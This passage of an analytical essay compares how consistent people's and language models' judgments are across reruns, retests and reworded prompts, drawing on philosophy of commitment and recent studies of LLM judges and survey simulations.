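Researchers can see a model's spread directly. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each predicted emojis for the same tweets five times, at a temperature of only 0.2. More than half of the tweets got inconsistent answers, although both models were highly consistent on mathematics. If five answers aren't all the same, at least four of the ten pairs differ, so two runs disagreed on at least a fifth of the tweets on average. That minimum is close to the 23% for people choosing between candidates, but an emoji task offers more ways to differ.

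A fresh context, however, restarts only the conversation. The model's weights come from one course of training, and training it again with the data in a different random order would produce a somewhat different model. Running the same model again is therefore like copying a person just before she hears the question, which disguised retests already approximate. Training the model again is closer to copying her at age ten and letting the copies grow up separately. The argument that people seem stable because we see only one course of each life is much weaker if it compares unseen variation across whole lives with visible variation across single conversations.

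*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) uses the game of 20 questions to argue for a deeper difference. A person playing the game thinks of an object and keeps it in mind. A dialogue agent generates answers that fit its earlier ones without settling on an object, and each answer narrows the set of objects it could still name. Copies of the person made halfway through the game would all reveal the same object at the end, while runs of the agent from the same point could reveal different ones, although a player who saw only one game might never notice.

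This supports the claim that answers can be consistent along one course even if they would vary widely across courses. It also counts against treating people like models, because the person really has settled the matter. The contrast may be less sharp for newer systems, since a reasoning model can write its chosen object in its notes before the first question. If those notes stay in its input, later runs should mostly name the same object.

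### Stability that people create for themselves

Memory and commitment keep people's answers consistent, and it isn't obvious that a fair comparison should remove them. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people make plans because they have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others and with their later selves. A plan serves these purposes only if the person who made it doesn't keep reconsidering it. Suppose a woman has no reason to prefer the coast road to the inland road, picks the coast road, and tells her sister where to meet her. She will give the same answer an hour later. A copy of her might have picked the inland road, but that doesn't make her answer less stable, because she has settled the question and her sister can rely on her choice.

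Christine Korsgaard goes further in *Self-Constitution* (2009). She argues that people become unified agents by acting on principles they take to apply on other occasions too, and that someone who decided each case for that occasion alone would be a series of impulses rather than an agent. If Korsgaard is right, stripping away a person's commitments to find the true spread of her judgments also removes part of what made her one person. Keswani and colleagues raise a more modest possibility about the kidney choices. People may form their preferences by choosing, so that a later, simpler rule reflects their values better than their first answers did.

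These are good reasons to keep an answer, but not to think it was right. If the woman's sister wants to know where to meet her, only what the woman actually does matters. If a road planner treats her 20 identical answers as evidence that the coast road is better, he is mistaken, because her copies would have divided evenly. Bratman's reasons also apply much more to plans than to judgments of fact. It helps nobody when a fingerprint examiner stands by a mistaken exclusion because she has already signed the report. The kidney choices fall in between. Patients have some claim to a policy that doesn't change from Monday to Thursday, even if a different policy would have been just as defensible.

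Models can gain some of this stability if they keep their earlier answers. *CAPE* (2025) gave personality questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, and varied how many of its most recent answers it could see. The more it could see, the closer its pattern of answers came to the steadier one it gave with its whole history. *CAPE* attributes this to the model treating its earlier answers as examples to follow, and cautions that the answers may still be logically inconsistent. It is doubtful that this amounts to commitment in Bratman's sense, since the model may only be continuing a pattern. But if people keep their memories in a comparison and the model does not, people have a source of stability that the model lacks.

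### Matching the tests

Another difference makes models look too steady, because a model retested on identical text is not exposed to the changes in a disguised human retest, such as new names or a different mood. Lin argues that repeating a questionnaire on a model without memory measures the variance of its responses, whereas repeating it on people usually measures the stability of a trait over time.

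Changes to the text or the instructions can matter more than sampling. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a model judged answers to Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. An unchanged rerun altered 21.2% of the outcomes, though the overall score moved by only about a point. A "label-only" setup, in which the judge apparently gives just its verdict, altered about 49%, or 28.2 percentage points more. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), the judges run on the researchers' own machines used greedy decoding, so they had no sampling noise. Adding colloquial particles of the kind found in several varieties of English still flipped 12.0% of a Llama model's verdicts. Single kinds of text noise flipped about 2% of a GPT model's verdicts.

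The table pairs each way of testing people with its closest equivalent for models.

| Test of people | Closest test of a model | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised retest, with names or order changed | Fresh contexts, with the text slightly reworded or reordered | The person has lived through the gap |
| Repeat within one survey, after similar questions | One conversation with similar questions in between and the first answer deleted | People may keep traces of the answer, while deletion is complete |
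| Open retest, in which the person remembers her answer | One conversation with the earlier answer visible | The model has the exact words, and the person has a memory of them |
| Panel over several years | Later conversations with stored notes from earlier ones | Notes change the model's input but not its weights |
| First answer influenced by a random number | The same random number placed before the model's first answer | People may know that the number is meaningless |
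| One answer each from many people | One answer each from many different models | Models may have trained on much of the same text |
| Restart from an identical state | Fresh contexts with identical text | Nobody can do this with people |

The person and the model should also give the same number of answers, since twenty answers contain more disagreements than two. Even with a careful pairing, nobody knows how much rewording equals a week of someone's life, but a researcher can try several amounts and see whether the conclusion changes.

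Whether people or models look steadier can depend on which tests are compared. Comparing an open retest of people with fresh contexts of a model makes people look steadier, because only they can repeat an answer from memory. Comparing a disguised retest of people with a model given identical text makes the model look steadier, because only the people face changes. Jenke and King's comparison may favor the model in this second way. They had Claude play 1,500 respondents with the same age, party and other characteristics as their real ones, and the simulated respondents changed their answers far less often than people did. If each simulated respondent completed the survey in one conversation, its first answer was also still in its context. Jenke and King only wanted to check that bots had not contaminated their human sample, and the comparison is good enough for that.

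The argument explains part of the gap between people and models when people could remember their answers and the model could not. It can't explain results in which people were less steady than the models, and disguised retests suggest that it explains little on questions people don't recognise. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that models' judgments of what things are worth depended on how the question was put. It proposes a direct test in which people and models would go through the same protocol with the same items, to see whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for.
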